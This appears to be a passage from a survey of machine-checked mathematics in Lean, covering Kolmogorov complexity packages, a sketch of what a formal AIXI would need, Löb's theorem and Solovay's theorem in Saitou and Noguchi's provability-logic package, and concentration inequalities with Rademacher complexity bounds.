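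This part of the package also corrects Milovanov's published 2024 proof of these theorems. It includes a counterexample to one version of his Lemma 5, in which a single bound is meant to hold for all measures. The convergence theorem still holds, but some of the polynomial error bounds needed correction. Lean has checked the counterexample, so the only remaining doubt is whether the formal lemma matches the printed one.

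Cai, Downey, Epstein, Lempp and Miller proved in 2014 that for every noncomputable set $X$ there is an optimal prefix machine such that no truth-table reduction decides $X$ from the machine's random strings. In such a reduction, a program fixes all its questions about which strings are random before seeing any answers, along with the verdict for each combination of answers. Their proof of Lemma 4.3 appears to have a gap. Milovanov changed the construction at that point and then proved the theorem, but he notes that the five have not confirmed his reading. Lean can confirm the new proof, but it can't establish that the old one was incomplete, because a step that looks unjustified to one reader may have a short justification that was left out.

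The package also follows a corrected version of a paper by Dinowitz that connects complexity with dynamical systems, and it includes counterexamples to the original paper's false claims.

It is unclear how much of this code an AI system wrote. The description mentions neither AI assistance nor an outside reviewer, whereas *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) states that AI agents wrote its Lean code. Milovanov asked for feedback in February, but a copy of the thread from five days later has no replies. A script automatically searches the package for `sorry`, forbidden constructs and additional axioms, but there is no record of anyone independently checking that the definitions express the textbook concepts. Unchecked definitions are the main risk for anyone who wants to build on a development that grew this quickly.

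A user also has to choose the release that matches their version of Lean. The *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists version 0.2.0 for Lean 4.33.1 on 17 September, 0.3.0 for the older Lean 4.28 on 28 September, and 0.2.0 again for Lean 4.35 on 15 November.

Another Lean project, which af271 describes in *IcTheory*, has its own universal machine and its own versions of plain and prefix complexity. It formalizes a theory of incremental compression, which describes a string through a series of features. One of its main theorems is still incomplete, because a shortest program in the plain sense need not be shortest in the prefix sense.

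### What a formal AIXI would need

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r(e)$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probabilities of percepts for any sequence of actions, and $\xi$ is now the mixture of all such environments with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. For a history $h$ of actions and percepts, the value is

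$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl(r(e)+V(hae)\bigr),$$

with $V=0$ at the end of a fixed horizon. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum.

The formula makes the agent explore when exploring raises its expected total reward. In an example with two environments, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 in the first environment, which has weight 3/4, and 1 in the second, which has weight 1/4. Pulling left for $m$ steps yields $0.5m$. Pulling right once reveals which environment the agent is in, and choosing the better lever from then on yields an expected total of $0.625m-0.375$ over all $m$ steps. The agent therefore tries the right lever if it has more than three steps left. AIXI does the same calculation over infinitely many environments, which no program can do exactly.

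AIXI is graded "not found" because nobody appears to have formalized it. Much of its definition would be new work in Lean, starting with the environments. Milovanov's semimeasures assign probabilities to strings, whereas an environment also takes actions as input, and the probability of a percept must not depend on later actions. Someone would have to list all such environments that a program can approximate from below, and prove that their mixture is one of them. Mathlib's Markov kernels and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem could turn an agent and an environment into a distribution over infinite histories, but they require probabilities that add up to 1, so each semimeasure would need an extra outcome for "no further percept".

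The value function for a fixed horizon is easy to define by recursion on the number of steps left. With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, a user has to prove that the infinite sum converges and that some policy attains the maximum. An optimality proof has to compare AIXI with every other policy, including randomized ones.

Optimality can be defined in several ways. AIXI is optimal on average over the mixture $\xi$, which for a fixed horizon should follow from the definition by induction. Catt considers Pareto optimality too weak to be useful, and optimality in every environment too strong to achieve. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value over time in every environment of the class. No deterministic agent achieves this, but Catt describes a randomized one, Inq, that does. He also presents a proof that an asymptotically optimal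 agent will eventually be incapacitated, because it keeps trying actions that may be irreversible. All of these are paper proofs, and a formal definition of AIXI would make it feasible to formalize them in a proof assistant.

Some researchers would have a direct use for it. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central framework for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. It also argues that AIXI's supposed limitations should be stated rigorously. One of them is that AIXI is separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

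The nearest Lean work, Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, deals with a different kind of agent. It formalizes reinforcement-learning algorithms such as linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of states from experience. It follows Mathlib's structure so that its results can be moved there, but it contains no universal mixture of environments.

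## Löb's theorem and provability logic, up to 2026

Lean covers provability logic far better than it covers AIXI. One stand-alone package contains Löb's theorem, Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem, which identifies the general laws of provability that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. Other proof assistants cover parts of the subject, mostly the purely modal ones.

### Löb's theorem from a fixed point

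Gödel's proof uses a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a theory $T$ proves a sentence $H$ that is equivalent to its own provability, so that $T \vdash H \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner)$. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) reports that Georg Kreisel replied a year later that the answer depends on the provability predicate. He constructed one predicate for which $T$ proves such sentences and another for which $T$ neither proves nor refutes them. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that $T$ proves $H$ when $\mathrm{Pr}$ is Gödel's own predicate.

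Write $\Box A$ for $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner A\urcorner)$. Löb's theorem states that if $T \vdash \Box A \to A$, then $T \vdash A$. Henkin's sentence meets the condition by definition. The theorem holds for every theory with the diagonal lemma and a predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions D1 to D3. Benjamin Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, a set of lecture notes, proves it by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula $\mathrm{Pr}(x) \to A$. Suppose that $T \vdash \Box A \to A$. Then there is a sentence $B$ for which $T$ proves each of the following lines:

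1. $B \leftrightarrow (\Box B \to A)$, by the diagonal lemma.
2. $\Box(B \to (\Box B \to A))$, by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. $\Box B \to \Box(\Box B \to A)$, by D2 from line 2.
4. $\Box B \to (\Box\Box B \to \Box A)$, by D2 from line 3.
5. $\Box B \to \Box\Box B$, by D3.
6. $\Box B \to \Box A$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $\Box B \to A$, from line 6 and the assumption $\Box A \to A$.
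8. $B$, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. $\Box B$, by D1 from line 8.
10. $A$, from lines 7 and 9.

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box A \to A$ only for sentences $A$ that it also proves. This looks odd because $\Box A \to A$ states only that $A$ is true if it has a proof. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where $A$ is the contradiction $\bot$. The sentence $\Box\bot \to \bot$ expresses the consistency of $T$, so if $T$ proves it, then $T$ proves $\bot$.

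$T$ can also carry out this argument about itself, which gives the formalized version of Löb's theorem:

$$T \vdash \Box(\Box A \to A) \to \Box A.$$

### The logic GL and its frames

GL treats $\Box$ as a symbol in its own right, with no arithmetic behind it. Its formulas consist of variables $p, q, \dots$, the constant $\bot$, the arrow $\to$ and $\Box$, and the other connectives are abbreviations. The axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two forms:

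$$\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B), \qquad \Box(\Box A \to A) \to \Box A.$$

The two rules are modus ponens, which yields $B$ from $A$ and $A \to B$, and necessitation, which yields $\Box A$ from $A$. The first axiom corresponds to D2, the second to the formalized version of Löb's theorem, and necessitation to D1. The formula $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$, which corresponds to D3, follows from these axioms and rules.

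To show that GL does not prove a formula, one uses Kripke frames. A Kripke frame is a set of worlds with arrows between some of them. Each variable is true or false at each world, and $\Box A$ is true at a world if $A$ is true at every world reached by an arrow from it. The frames for GL are finite, transitive (if arrows lead from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$, one leads from $x$ to $z$) and irreflexive (no arrow leads from a world to itself).

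For example, take three worlds with arrows from 0 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, and let $p$ be true only at world 2. Löb's axiom for $p$ comes out true everywhere:

| World | $p$ | $\Box p$ | $\Box p \to p$ | $\Box(\Box p \to p)$ | $\Box(\Box p \to p) \to \Box p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | true | true |

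No arrow leaves world 2, so every formula of the form $\Box A$ is true there. The fourth column shows that $\Box p \to p$ is false at world 1.

Löb's axiom is true on every such frame. Suppose $\Box A$ is false at a world $x$. Then $A$ is false at some world reachable from $x$. Since the frame is finite and has no cycles, there is a last such world $y$, with $A$ true at all worlds reachable from $y$. So $\Box A$ is true and $A$ is false at $y$, which makes $\Box A \to A$ false at $y$ and $\Box(\Box A \to A)$ false at $x$. The argument fails if a world has an arrow to itself. For example, if that is the only world and $p$ is false there, then $\Box(\Box p \to p)$ is true and $\Box p$ is false.

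GL therefore proves only formulas that are true at every world of every finite frame of this kind, whatever the values of the variables, and it does not prove $\Box p \to p$. Krister Segerberg proved the modal completeness theorem, the converse result that GL proves every formula with this property.

### Solovay's theorem

A realization assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each variable. Under a realization $f$, a modal formula $A$ becomes a sentence $f(A)$, in which $\Box$ means "PA proves". Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that

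$$\mathrm{GL} \vdash A \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash f(A) \text{ for every realization } f.$$

The left-to-right half follows from the derivability conditions and the formalized version of Löb's theorem. For the other half, suppose that GL does not prove $A$. By modal completeness, $A$ is false at some world $r$ of a finite frame, and we can discard the worlds that cannot be reached from $r$. Solovay added a new world 0 with arrows to all the others and constructed, for each world $w$, a sentence $S_w$ stating that a certain computation ends at $w$. The computation starts at 0 and moves along an arrow to $w$ when it finds a proof in PA that it will not end at $w$.

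The computation does in fact stay at 0, since it could move only if PA proved something false. Let $f(p)$ be the statement that the computation ends at a world where $p$ is true. Then PA proves $S_r \to \neg f(A)$. If PA also proved $f(A)$, it would prove $\neg S_r$, and the computation would move to $r$, which it never does.

A frame with a single world at which $p$ is false is enough to refute $\Box p \to p$. Since $p$ is true nowhere, $f(p)$ amounts to $\bot$, so PA does not prove $\Box\bot \to \bot$, which expresses PA's consistency.

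Solovay also found the laws that are true, whether or not PA can prove them. These laws form the logic S, which adds every formula $\Box A \to A$ to the theorems of GL and keeps modus ponens but drops necessitation. Necessitation would make S inconsistent, because applying it to $\Box\bot \to \bot$ would give $\Box(\Box\bot \to \bot)$, from which Löb's axiom gives $\Box\bot$, and then $\bot$ follows by modus ponens.

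### The modal side in HOL Light and Rocq

Until 2024, formal work on GL mostly treated it as a modal logic. Saitou and Noguchi credit John Harrison with such results in HOL Light, though they could not determine when he proved them. Rajeev Goré and Kelly wrote an automated prover for GL.

Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi proved the modal completeness theorem for the provability logic GL in HOL Light and built a solver on it. The solver uses a calculus in which each formula carries a label for a world, so that the rules follow the truth conditions on a frame. HOL Light users can call the solver as a tactic to prove simple theorems of GL. That the search always ends has been proved only on paper, not in HOL Light. Saitou and Noguchi defined the same calculus in Lean and had to prove termination, because Lean does not accept a recursive definition without such a proof. Their version cannot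 run as a tactic, and they concede that the HOL Light version is more useful in practice.

Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito used Rocq to check Brighton's argument that cut elimination terminates for one set of rules for GL, a question logicians had debated for years. The cut rule lets a proof use a lemma, and a cut elimination procedure turns any proof into one without lemmas. Férée and colleagues checked a theorem on uniform interpolation for GL, a strong property of how formulas can be simplified to fewer variables. They found that the published construction was incomplete and corrected it.

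None of this work connects $\Box$ with an actual provability predicate, so none of it yields a theorem about what PA can prove.

### Löb's theorem in Isabelle

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein wrote the first formal proof of Löb's theorem that Bailitis knew of, using the proof assistant Agda. Their proof is about formalizations of dependent type theory instead of arithmetic. Bailitis wanted to prove a version for PA in Rocq with the synthetic method that had made the proof of the first incompleteness theorem much shorter. He proved that this method cannot work, because a predicate obtained from Church's thesis can violate the conditions that Löb's theorem needs. His argument adapts a trick of Andrzej Mostowski's.

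He had not yet proved the third derivability condition (D3) for his own provability predicate in Rocq, and instead formalized Löb's theorem in Isabelle for Paulson's predicate. The result is therefore about the set theory HF, not PA.

### The Lean package

Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi's package, Formalized Formal Logic, works with arithmetic throughout. Its proofs of both incompleteness theorems became sorry-free on 4 September 2024, and its proof of Solovay's theorem on 6 April 2025. The hypotheses of the main theorems, as Saitou and Noguchi reported them in September 2026, are:

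| Theorem | $T$ contains at least | Other hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incompleteness | $R_0$ | $\Delta_1$-definable, $\Sigma_1$-sound | $T$ neither proves nor refutes some sentence |
| Gödel–Rosser | $I\Sigma_1$ | a program can list the axioms; consistent | same |
| Second incompleteness | $I\Sigma_1$ | $\Delta_1$-definable, consistent | $T$ does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ |
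| Löb | $I\Sigma_1$ | $\Delta_1$-definable | if $T \vdash \Box A \to A$, then $T \vdash A$ |
| Solovay, first | $I\Sigma_1$ | $\Delta_1$-definable, $\Sigma_1$-sound | GL gives the laws that $T$ proves about its own provability |
| Solovay, second | $I\Sigma_1$ | $\Delta_1$-definable, all axioms true | S gives the true laws |

$R_0$ is a very weak theory. Its axioms give the sum and product of each pair of particular numbers, the inequality of each pair of distinct numbers, and the list of numbers below each number, but they include no general law such as $x + y = y + x$. $I\Sigma_1$ has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, plus induction for $\Sigma_1$ formulas. A theory is $\Delta_1$-definable if "is an axiom" and "is not an axiom" both have $\Sigma_1$ definitions, which in effect means a program can decide whether a sentence is an axiom. A theory is $\Sigma_1$-sound if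 every $\Sigma_1$ sentence it proves is true.

Saitou and Noguchi also proved that PA and $I\Sigma_1$ have these properties, so a user can apply the theorems to PA without further work.

The second theorem is slightly weaker for a theory whose axioms a program can list but not recognize. Craig's trick replaces these axioms with an equivalent set that a program can recognize. The Lean theorem then shows that $T$ does not prove the consistency of the replacement. Getting the same result for $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ itself would require carrying out the trick inside arithmetic.

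The Lean version of Solovay's first theorem is more general than the original because it also covers consistent theories that prove false $\Sigma_1$ sentences. An example is $T = \mathrm{PA} + \neg\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, which is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem but proves $\Box\bot$, where $\Box$ stands for provability in $T$. Its provability logic is GL with the additional axiom $\Box\bot$, which implies $\Box A$ for every sentence $A$. In general, the additional axiom is $\Box\Box\cdots\Box\bot$ with the fewest boxes for which the theory proves it. If the theory proves no sentence of this form, its provability logic is GL.

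### Arguing in models

To prove D3, Paulson had to derive facts about coded formulas and proofs in the calculus of HF. Saitou and Noguchi avoided most derivations of this kind by using the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which says that $T$ proves every sentence that is true in all models of $T$. They first proved this theorem in Lean. Then, to show $I\Sigma_1 \vdash \varphi$, they took an arbitrary model $V$ of $I\Sigma_1$ and proved in Lean that $\varphi$ is true in $V$.

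The project's older documentation, Formalized Formal Logic, illustrates this with exponentiation, which has no symbol in the language of arithmetic. The user defines a relation on $V$ that expresses $y = 2^x$, gives a formula for it, and proves in Lean that every $x$ in $V$ has such a $y$. The completeness theorem turns this into a proof in $I\Sigma_1$ that $2^x$ always exists. Since the elements of $V$ obey the laws of arithmetic, many of Mathlib's algebraic lemmas apply directly.

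$V$ may contain elements larger than every standard natural number, so ordinary induction is not valid there. The user can do induction only on properties with a suitably simple definition, such as a $\Sigma_1$ formula, and has to show each time that the property has one. Saitou and Noguchi mostly use Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs, for this step.

Saitou and Noguchi also coded finite sets as numbers in arithmetic. An element $x$ belongs to the set coded by $y$ if digit $x$ of $y$ in binary, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so it codes the set $\{0, 1, 3\}$. Paulson had chosen HF because sets make it easier to code syntax, and coding sets as numbers offers much the same advantage within arithmetic. Terms, formulas and proofs are built step by step, so they proved one general theorem that turns a description of the steps into a definition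 in arithmetic, together with an induction principle.

The proof of D3 shows that if a $\Sigma_1$ sentence $\sigma$ is true in $V$, then so is "$\sigma$ is provable". Since this holds for every $V$, $I\Sigma_1$ proves $\sigma \to \Box\sigma$. Some formulas still have to be written out, because $T \nvdash \mathrm{Con}(T)$ is about a particular sentence, which readers must be able to inspect.

### Provability as an interface

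The other device keeps these details out of the main theorems. In the package, a provability predicate is any formula with a proof of D1. D2 and D3 are separate properties that a predicate may or may not have, and so are two others:

- Kreisel's condition: if $T \vdash \Box A$, then $T \vdash A$.
- Rosser's condition: if $T \vdash \neg A$, then $T \vdash \neg\Box A$.

The diagonal lemma is also an assumption at this level. Each theorem is then stated with only the assumptions its proof requires. Löb's theorem requires D2 and D3, and its proof is the ten-line argument above, which uses no numbers or codes. The first incompleteness theorem requires Kreisel's condition or, in Rosser's version, Rosser's condition. Once Saitou and Noguchi had constructed the standard predicate and proved its properties, the concrete theorems followed immediately.

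Popescu and Traytel's Isabelle framework uses the same idea, and the Lean package adds an instance for arithmetic. The package also includes a concrete version of Robert Jeroslow's theorem, which Popescu and Traytel had proved only abstractly. Jeroslow's theorem is a variant of the second incompleteness theorem in which consistency means that no sentence is both provable and refutable.

### Were they first?

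Saitou and Noguchi claim to be the first to prove both incompleteness theorems within arithmetic, and Bailitis's thesis independently supports this. The thesis is dated 20 August 2024, fifteen days before the Lean proofs were complete. The only proof of the second theorem without additional axioms that he knew of was Paulson's, which is about sets.

Saitou and Noguchi make a similar claim for the arithmetical side of provability logic. Bailitis's proof of Löb's theorem had already connected provability with a concrete predicate, though again for HF. I found no earlier formal proof of Solovay's theorem in any system.

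### Work with and without AI

According to Saitou and Noguchi, the three main results contain no AI-generated code. They identify the versions of the code in which each proof became complete, so that readers can check this. The versions establish what code existed on which date, but readers have to rely on Saitou and Noguchi's statement that a person wrote it.

For later parts of the package, one author writes the formal statement of each main theorem and plans its proof, then has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, fill in the proof, with hints such as which induction to use. This division of labour suits proofs in logic because Lean requires every case of an induction, whereas on paper an author works out a few representative cases and omits the rest.

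Their main example is the classification of provability logics, which Lev Beklemishev completed on paper in 1990. It describes every set of laws that can arise when one theory proves statements about provability in another. Formalizing it and reorganizing the provability-logic code took about three weeks of actual work. Because a person wrote the formal statements, there is less of the usual worry about AI-written definitions.

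In a separate experiment, a language model also wrote the definitions and statements. The goal was to show that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that Goodstein sequences, which grow enormously before they fall to 0, always end. The code has no `sorry` and no additional axioms, but people were still checking the definitions and statements in September 2026, so Saitou and Noguchi do not count the experiment among their results.

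### Fixed points, bounded proofs and interpretability

The modal fixed-point theorem is in the package. Suppose that every occurrence of $p$ in $A(p)$ is inside a $\Box$. Then there is a formula $D$, built from the other variables of $A$, such that $\mathrm{GL} \vdash D \leftrightarrow A(D)$, and GL proves any two such formulas equivalent. Three cases cover the self-referential sentences mentioned so far:

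| Sentence | Equivalence | Solution $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's | $p \leftrightarrow \neg\Box p$ | $\neg\Box\bot$ |
| Henkin's | $p \leftrightarrow \Box p$ | $\top$ (true) |
| $B$ in the proof of Löb's theorem | $p \leftrightarrow (\Box p \to q)$ | $\Box q \to q$ |

Gödel's sentence is thus equivalent to consistency, and Henkin's is provable. The same theorem helps determine whether programs that search for proofs about each other will cooperate. In Lean, a user can compute $D$ from a formal derivation in GL, but has to enter the derivation by hand because the package cannot search for it automatically. Gignoux had formalized a special case in Lean, for formulas of the form $\Box A$ or $\neg\Box\neg A$.

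Real programs can search only through proofs up to some length, so applying Löb's theorem to them requires a bounded form, in which $\Box_k A$ means that $A$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. No formal proof of a bounded form turned up, so its grade is "not found". Adapting the ten-line proof would require estimating how much each use of D1, D2 or D3 lengthens the proofs, and the Lean interface does not record proof lengths.

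The package does have some results on the size of proofs. For a number $e$ and a function $f$ with a $\Sigma_1$ definition, it constructs a sentence that $T$ proves, but only by proofs whose code is at least $f(e)$. One choice of $f$ starts with $e$ and applies the map $n \mapsto 2^n$ $e$ times. For $e = 3$, this gives 8, then 256, then $2^{256}$. A proof of $n$ characters has a code of roughly $2^n$, so these proofs need about 256 characters. For $e = 4$, they need about $2^{65{,}536}$, far more than anyone could write down. Saitou and Noguchi regard these results as a first step towards a theory of feasible proofs.

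Proof assistant libraries cover interpretability logic only partially. One theory interprets another if some translation turns all theorems of the second into theorems of the first, and interpretability logic adds a symbol for this relation to GL. In a separate repository, Saitou and Noguchi have formalized some weak interpretability logics and the frame conditions that match some of the axioms. They have not formalized modal completeness or an analogue of Solovay's theorem. Rovira has also worked on frame conditions in Agda.

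Interpretations between theories do not appear to have been formalized in any proof assistant. This gap also affects the incompleteness theorems. The package page for Formalized Formal Logic's *Foundation* lists a proof that ZFC is consistent relative to Lean's logic. But deriving the incompleteness theorems for set theory from those for PA would require formalizing the interpretation of PA in set theory.

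Two known results in provability logic still have a `sorry` in their proofs. One concerns the theory obtained by adding to $T$ the axiom $\Box\sigma \to \sigma$ for every $\Sigma_1$ sentence $\sigma$. The logic D, which lies strictly between GL and S, describes what this theory can prove about provability in $T$. The other result is a stronger form of Solovay's theorem, in which a single realization refutes every formula that GL does not prove. According to Saitou and Noguchi, the classification theorem does not depend on either result.

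Every Lean result in this area is graded "in a stand-alone package". The project takes algebra, orders and the definition of a computable predicate from Mathlib, but defines its own formulas, formal proofs, theories of arithmetic and modal logic. Saitou and Noguchi survey earlier formalizations and mention no work in Mathlib on incompleteness or provability logic.

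## Concentration inequalities, Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes bounds, 2025 and 2026

Learning theory in Lean depends on Mathlib much more than provability logic does. The machine-checked bounds of 2019 to 2021 covered finite hypothesis classes and decision stumps. Since 2025, several stand-alone Lean packages have added bounds for general infinite classes. All of these packages need concentration inequalities, and Mathlib has only some of them.

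### Hoeffding, McDiarmid and Bernstein

A random variable $X$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $c$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]\le e^{ct^2/2}\quad\text{for every real }t.$$

This forces $X$ to have mean 0, and a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance $c$ gives equality. To get a tail bound, apply Markov's inequality to $e^{tX}$ for $t>0$. The probability that $X\ge\varepsilon$ is then at most $e^{-t\varepsilon+ct^2/2}$, and the best choice, $t=\varepsilon/c$, gives

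$$\Pr[X\ge\varepsilon]\le e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2c)}.$$

Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* contains this bound and two facts needed to apply it. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable with mean 0 and values in $[a,b]$ has parameter $(b-a)^2/4$. When independent variables are summed, their parameters add. For $n$ independent losses in $[0,1]$, the sum of the deviations from their mean therefore has parameter $n/4$, which gives Hoeffding's inequality: the average loss exceeds its mean by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. Without independence, Mathlib's rule for sums gives the parameter $n^2/4$ and the bound $e^{-2\varepsilon^2}$, which does not improve with more data.

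The same file contains the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for dependent sequences in which each term is sub-Gaussian given the past. Textbooks usually state it for martingales with bounded steps. Kiran (2025) asked for that version in *How difficult would it be to formalise Azuma-hoeffding?*, and Degenne replied that Mathlib lacked it but that it should not be very hard to prove. The proof still needed a conditional form of Hoeffding's lemma. An April 2026 copy of the file still has only the sub-Gaussian version.

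McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of a sample. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, a lecture note, states it for independent $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and a function $f$ whose value changes by at most $c_i$ when only its $i$-th argument changes:

$$\Pr\bigl[f(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\bigr]\le\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Bigr).$$

The usual proof reveals the variables one at a time and tracks the conditional expectation of $f$, which is a martingale. Given the earlier variables, the change from revealing $X_i$ lies in an interval of length at most $c_i$, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter $c_i^2/4$. The result follows from the sub-Gaussian tail bound, with the sum of these parameters as its parameter.

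Bernstein's inequality uses the variance $v$ of a single loss. For losses in $[0,1]$ it bounds the same probability as Hoeffding's by

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2v+2\varepsilon/3}\Bigr).$$

The gain is large when errors are rare. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then $v=0.0099$. With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, Bernstein's inequality bounds the gap by about 0.0025, and Hoeffding's by 0.0122.

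| Inequality | Mathlib (April 2026 file) | Stand-alone Lean package | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | yes | not needed | yes | yes |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | sub-Gaussian form | FormalSLT | not found | not found |
| McDiarmid | not found | Sonoda and colleagues | yes | not found |
| Bernstein | not found | FormalSLT, with sample variance | yes | yes |
| Gaussian Lipschitz | not found | Zhang and colleagues | not found | not found |

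Isabelle was ahead here, as Emin Karayel and Yong Kiam Tan had contributed a collection of concentration inequalities, including Bernstein's and McDiarmid's, to the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2023. Sonoda and colleagues used the Isabelle statements to check the form of their Lean statements, but had to write the proofs themselves. In Rocq, Affeldt and co-authors proved Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities for general measures in 2025, not only for the discrete distributions that Bagnall and Stewart had treated.

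### What Rademacher complexity measures

The union bound is useless for an infinite class, because it adds up one failure probability per hypothesis. Rademacher complexity replaces the number of hypotheses with a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. Let $F$ be a class of real-valued functions, such as the losses of all hypotheses, and let $S=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be a sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign $\sigma_k$, which is $1$ or $-1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity averages the best match between a function and the signs:

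$$\widehat{R}_n(F;S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{\sigma\in\{-1,1\}^n}\ \sup_{f\in F}\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\sigma_k f(x_k)\Bigr|.$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n(F)$ is the expected value of the empirical Rademacher complexity over samples. A class that can produce every pattern of $1$ and $-1$ on the sample has complexity 1, the maximum for functions with values in $[-1,1]$. A class containing only the constant function 1 has complexity 0.375 for $n=4$, because four random signs do not always cancel.

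Without the absolute value, the constant function would have complexity 0. Textbooks use both versions. Sonoda and colleagues define both and prove lemmas comparing them.

The formal definition of complexity uses a supremum, and Lean sets the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0. The class of all linear functions on the real line, with no limit on their slopes, therefore has complexity 0, although the correct value is infinite. The theorems exclude this case by assuming $|f(x)|\le b$ for every function $f$ and every input $x$.

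### The Rademacher bound step by step

Sonoda and colleagues presented their bound at the conference Interactive Theorem Proving in 2026. It concerns the largest gap between sample average and expectation over the whole class, which they call the uniform deviation:

$$U(S)=\sup_{f\in F}\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n f(x_k)-\mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr|.$$

A bound on $U$ covers whatever hypothesis a training method picks. The proof has four steps.

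1. Symmetrization. Draw a second, imaginary sample $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$. Since $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the expected average of $f$ on it, $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is at most the expectation of $\sup_f|\frac1n\sum_k(f(x_k)-f(x'_k))|$. Swapping $x_k$ with $x'_k$ reverses the sign of one difference and leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so random signs $\sigma_k$ can multiply the differences without changing the expectation. The triangle inequality then separates the two samples, and each contributes $R_n(F)$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[U]\le 2R_n(F)$.
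2. Bounded differences. Replacing one example changes the average of each $f$ by at most $2b/n$, so it changes $U$ by at most $2b/n$.
3. McDiarmid's inequality. With $c_i=2b/n$, the squares add up to $4b^2/n$. The probability that $U$ exceeds its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2n/(2b^2)}$.
4. Tail bound. Combining these results gives
$$\Pr[U\ge 2R_n(F)+\varepsilon]\le e^{-\varepsilon^2n/(2b^2)}.$$

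Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ turns $\varepsilon$ into the confidence term $b\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For $b=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is $\sqrt{2\cdot 2.996/10{,}000}\approx 0.0245$.

For linear predictors $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le W$ and $\|x\|\le B$, Sonoda and colleagues proved that the complexity term $\widehat R_n$ is at most $BW/\sqrt n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum is at most $\frac{W}{n}\|\sum_k\sigma_kx_k\|$. The squared length of this sum, averaged over all signs, is $\sum_k\|x_k\|^2\le nB^2$, because the products of different terms cancel. With $B=W=1$ and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01. So with probability at least 95%, every such predictor's average output on the sample is within $0.02+0.0245=0.0445$ of its expected output, in any number of dimensions.

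A second Lean theorem gives the bound $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ in $d$ dimensions when each coordinate of $x$ has absolute value at most 1 and the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$ sum to at most 1. In a million dimensions this bound is 0.054, while the first theorem's is 10 because $x$ can have length 1,000.

Both results are about the outputs of predictors, but users want bounds on losses. The usual way to get them is a contraction inequality, which bounds the complexity of the losses by that of the predictors when a loss changes no faster than the prediction. Sonoda and colleagues left such an inequality for future work, and FormalSLT contains one.

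In their Lean proof of McDiarmid's inequality, Sonoda and colleagues avoided conditional expectations, whose abstract definition makes concrete calculations difficult. They integrated over the variables not yet revealed and derived the martingale property from independence. They had to prove again that functions were integrable after each change under an integral sign, and these proofs take up many of the lines in their lemmas.

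### Suprema over uncountable classes

Symmetrization takes the expectation of a supremum, which is defined only if the supremum is a measurable function of the sample. For an uncountable class, the supremum may not be measurable. Let $V$ be a nonmeasurable subset of $[0,1]$, and for each $i$ in $V$ let $f_i(x)$ be 1 if $x=i$ and 0 otherwise. Each $f_i$ is measurable. Draw one example $x$ uniformly from $[0,1]$. Every $f_i$ has expectation 0, so the uniform deviation is 1 if $x$ is in $V$ and 0 otherwise. The probability of a large deviation is therefore undefined, because $V$ is not measurable.

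In Lean, the tail bound would be false for this class. The integral of a nonmeasurable function is 0 by convention, so $R_1(F)$ would be 0, and for $\varepsilon=1$ the theorem would bound the measure of $V$ by $e^{-1/2}\approx 0.61$. But Mathlib gives a nonmeasurable set the measure of its smallest measurable cover, and one can choose $V$ so that this measure is 1.

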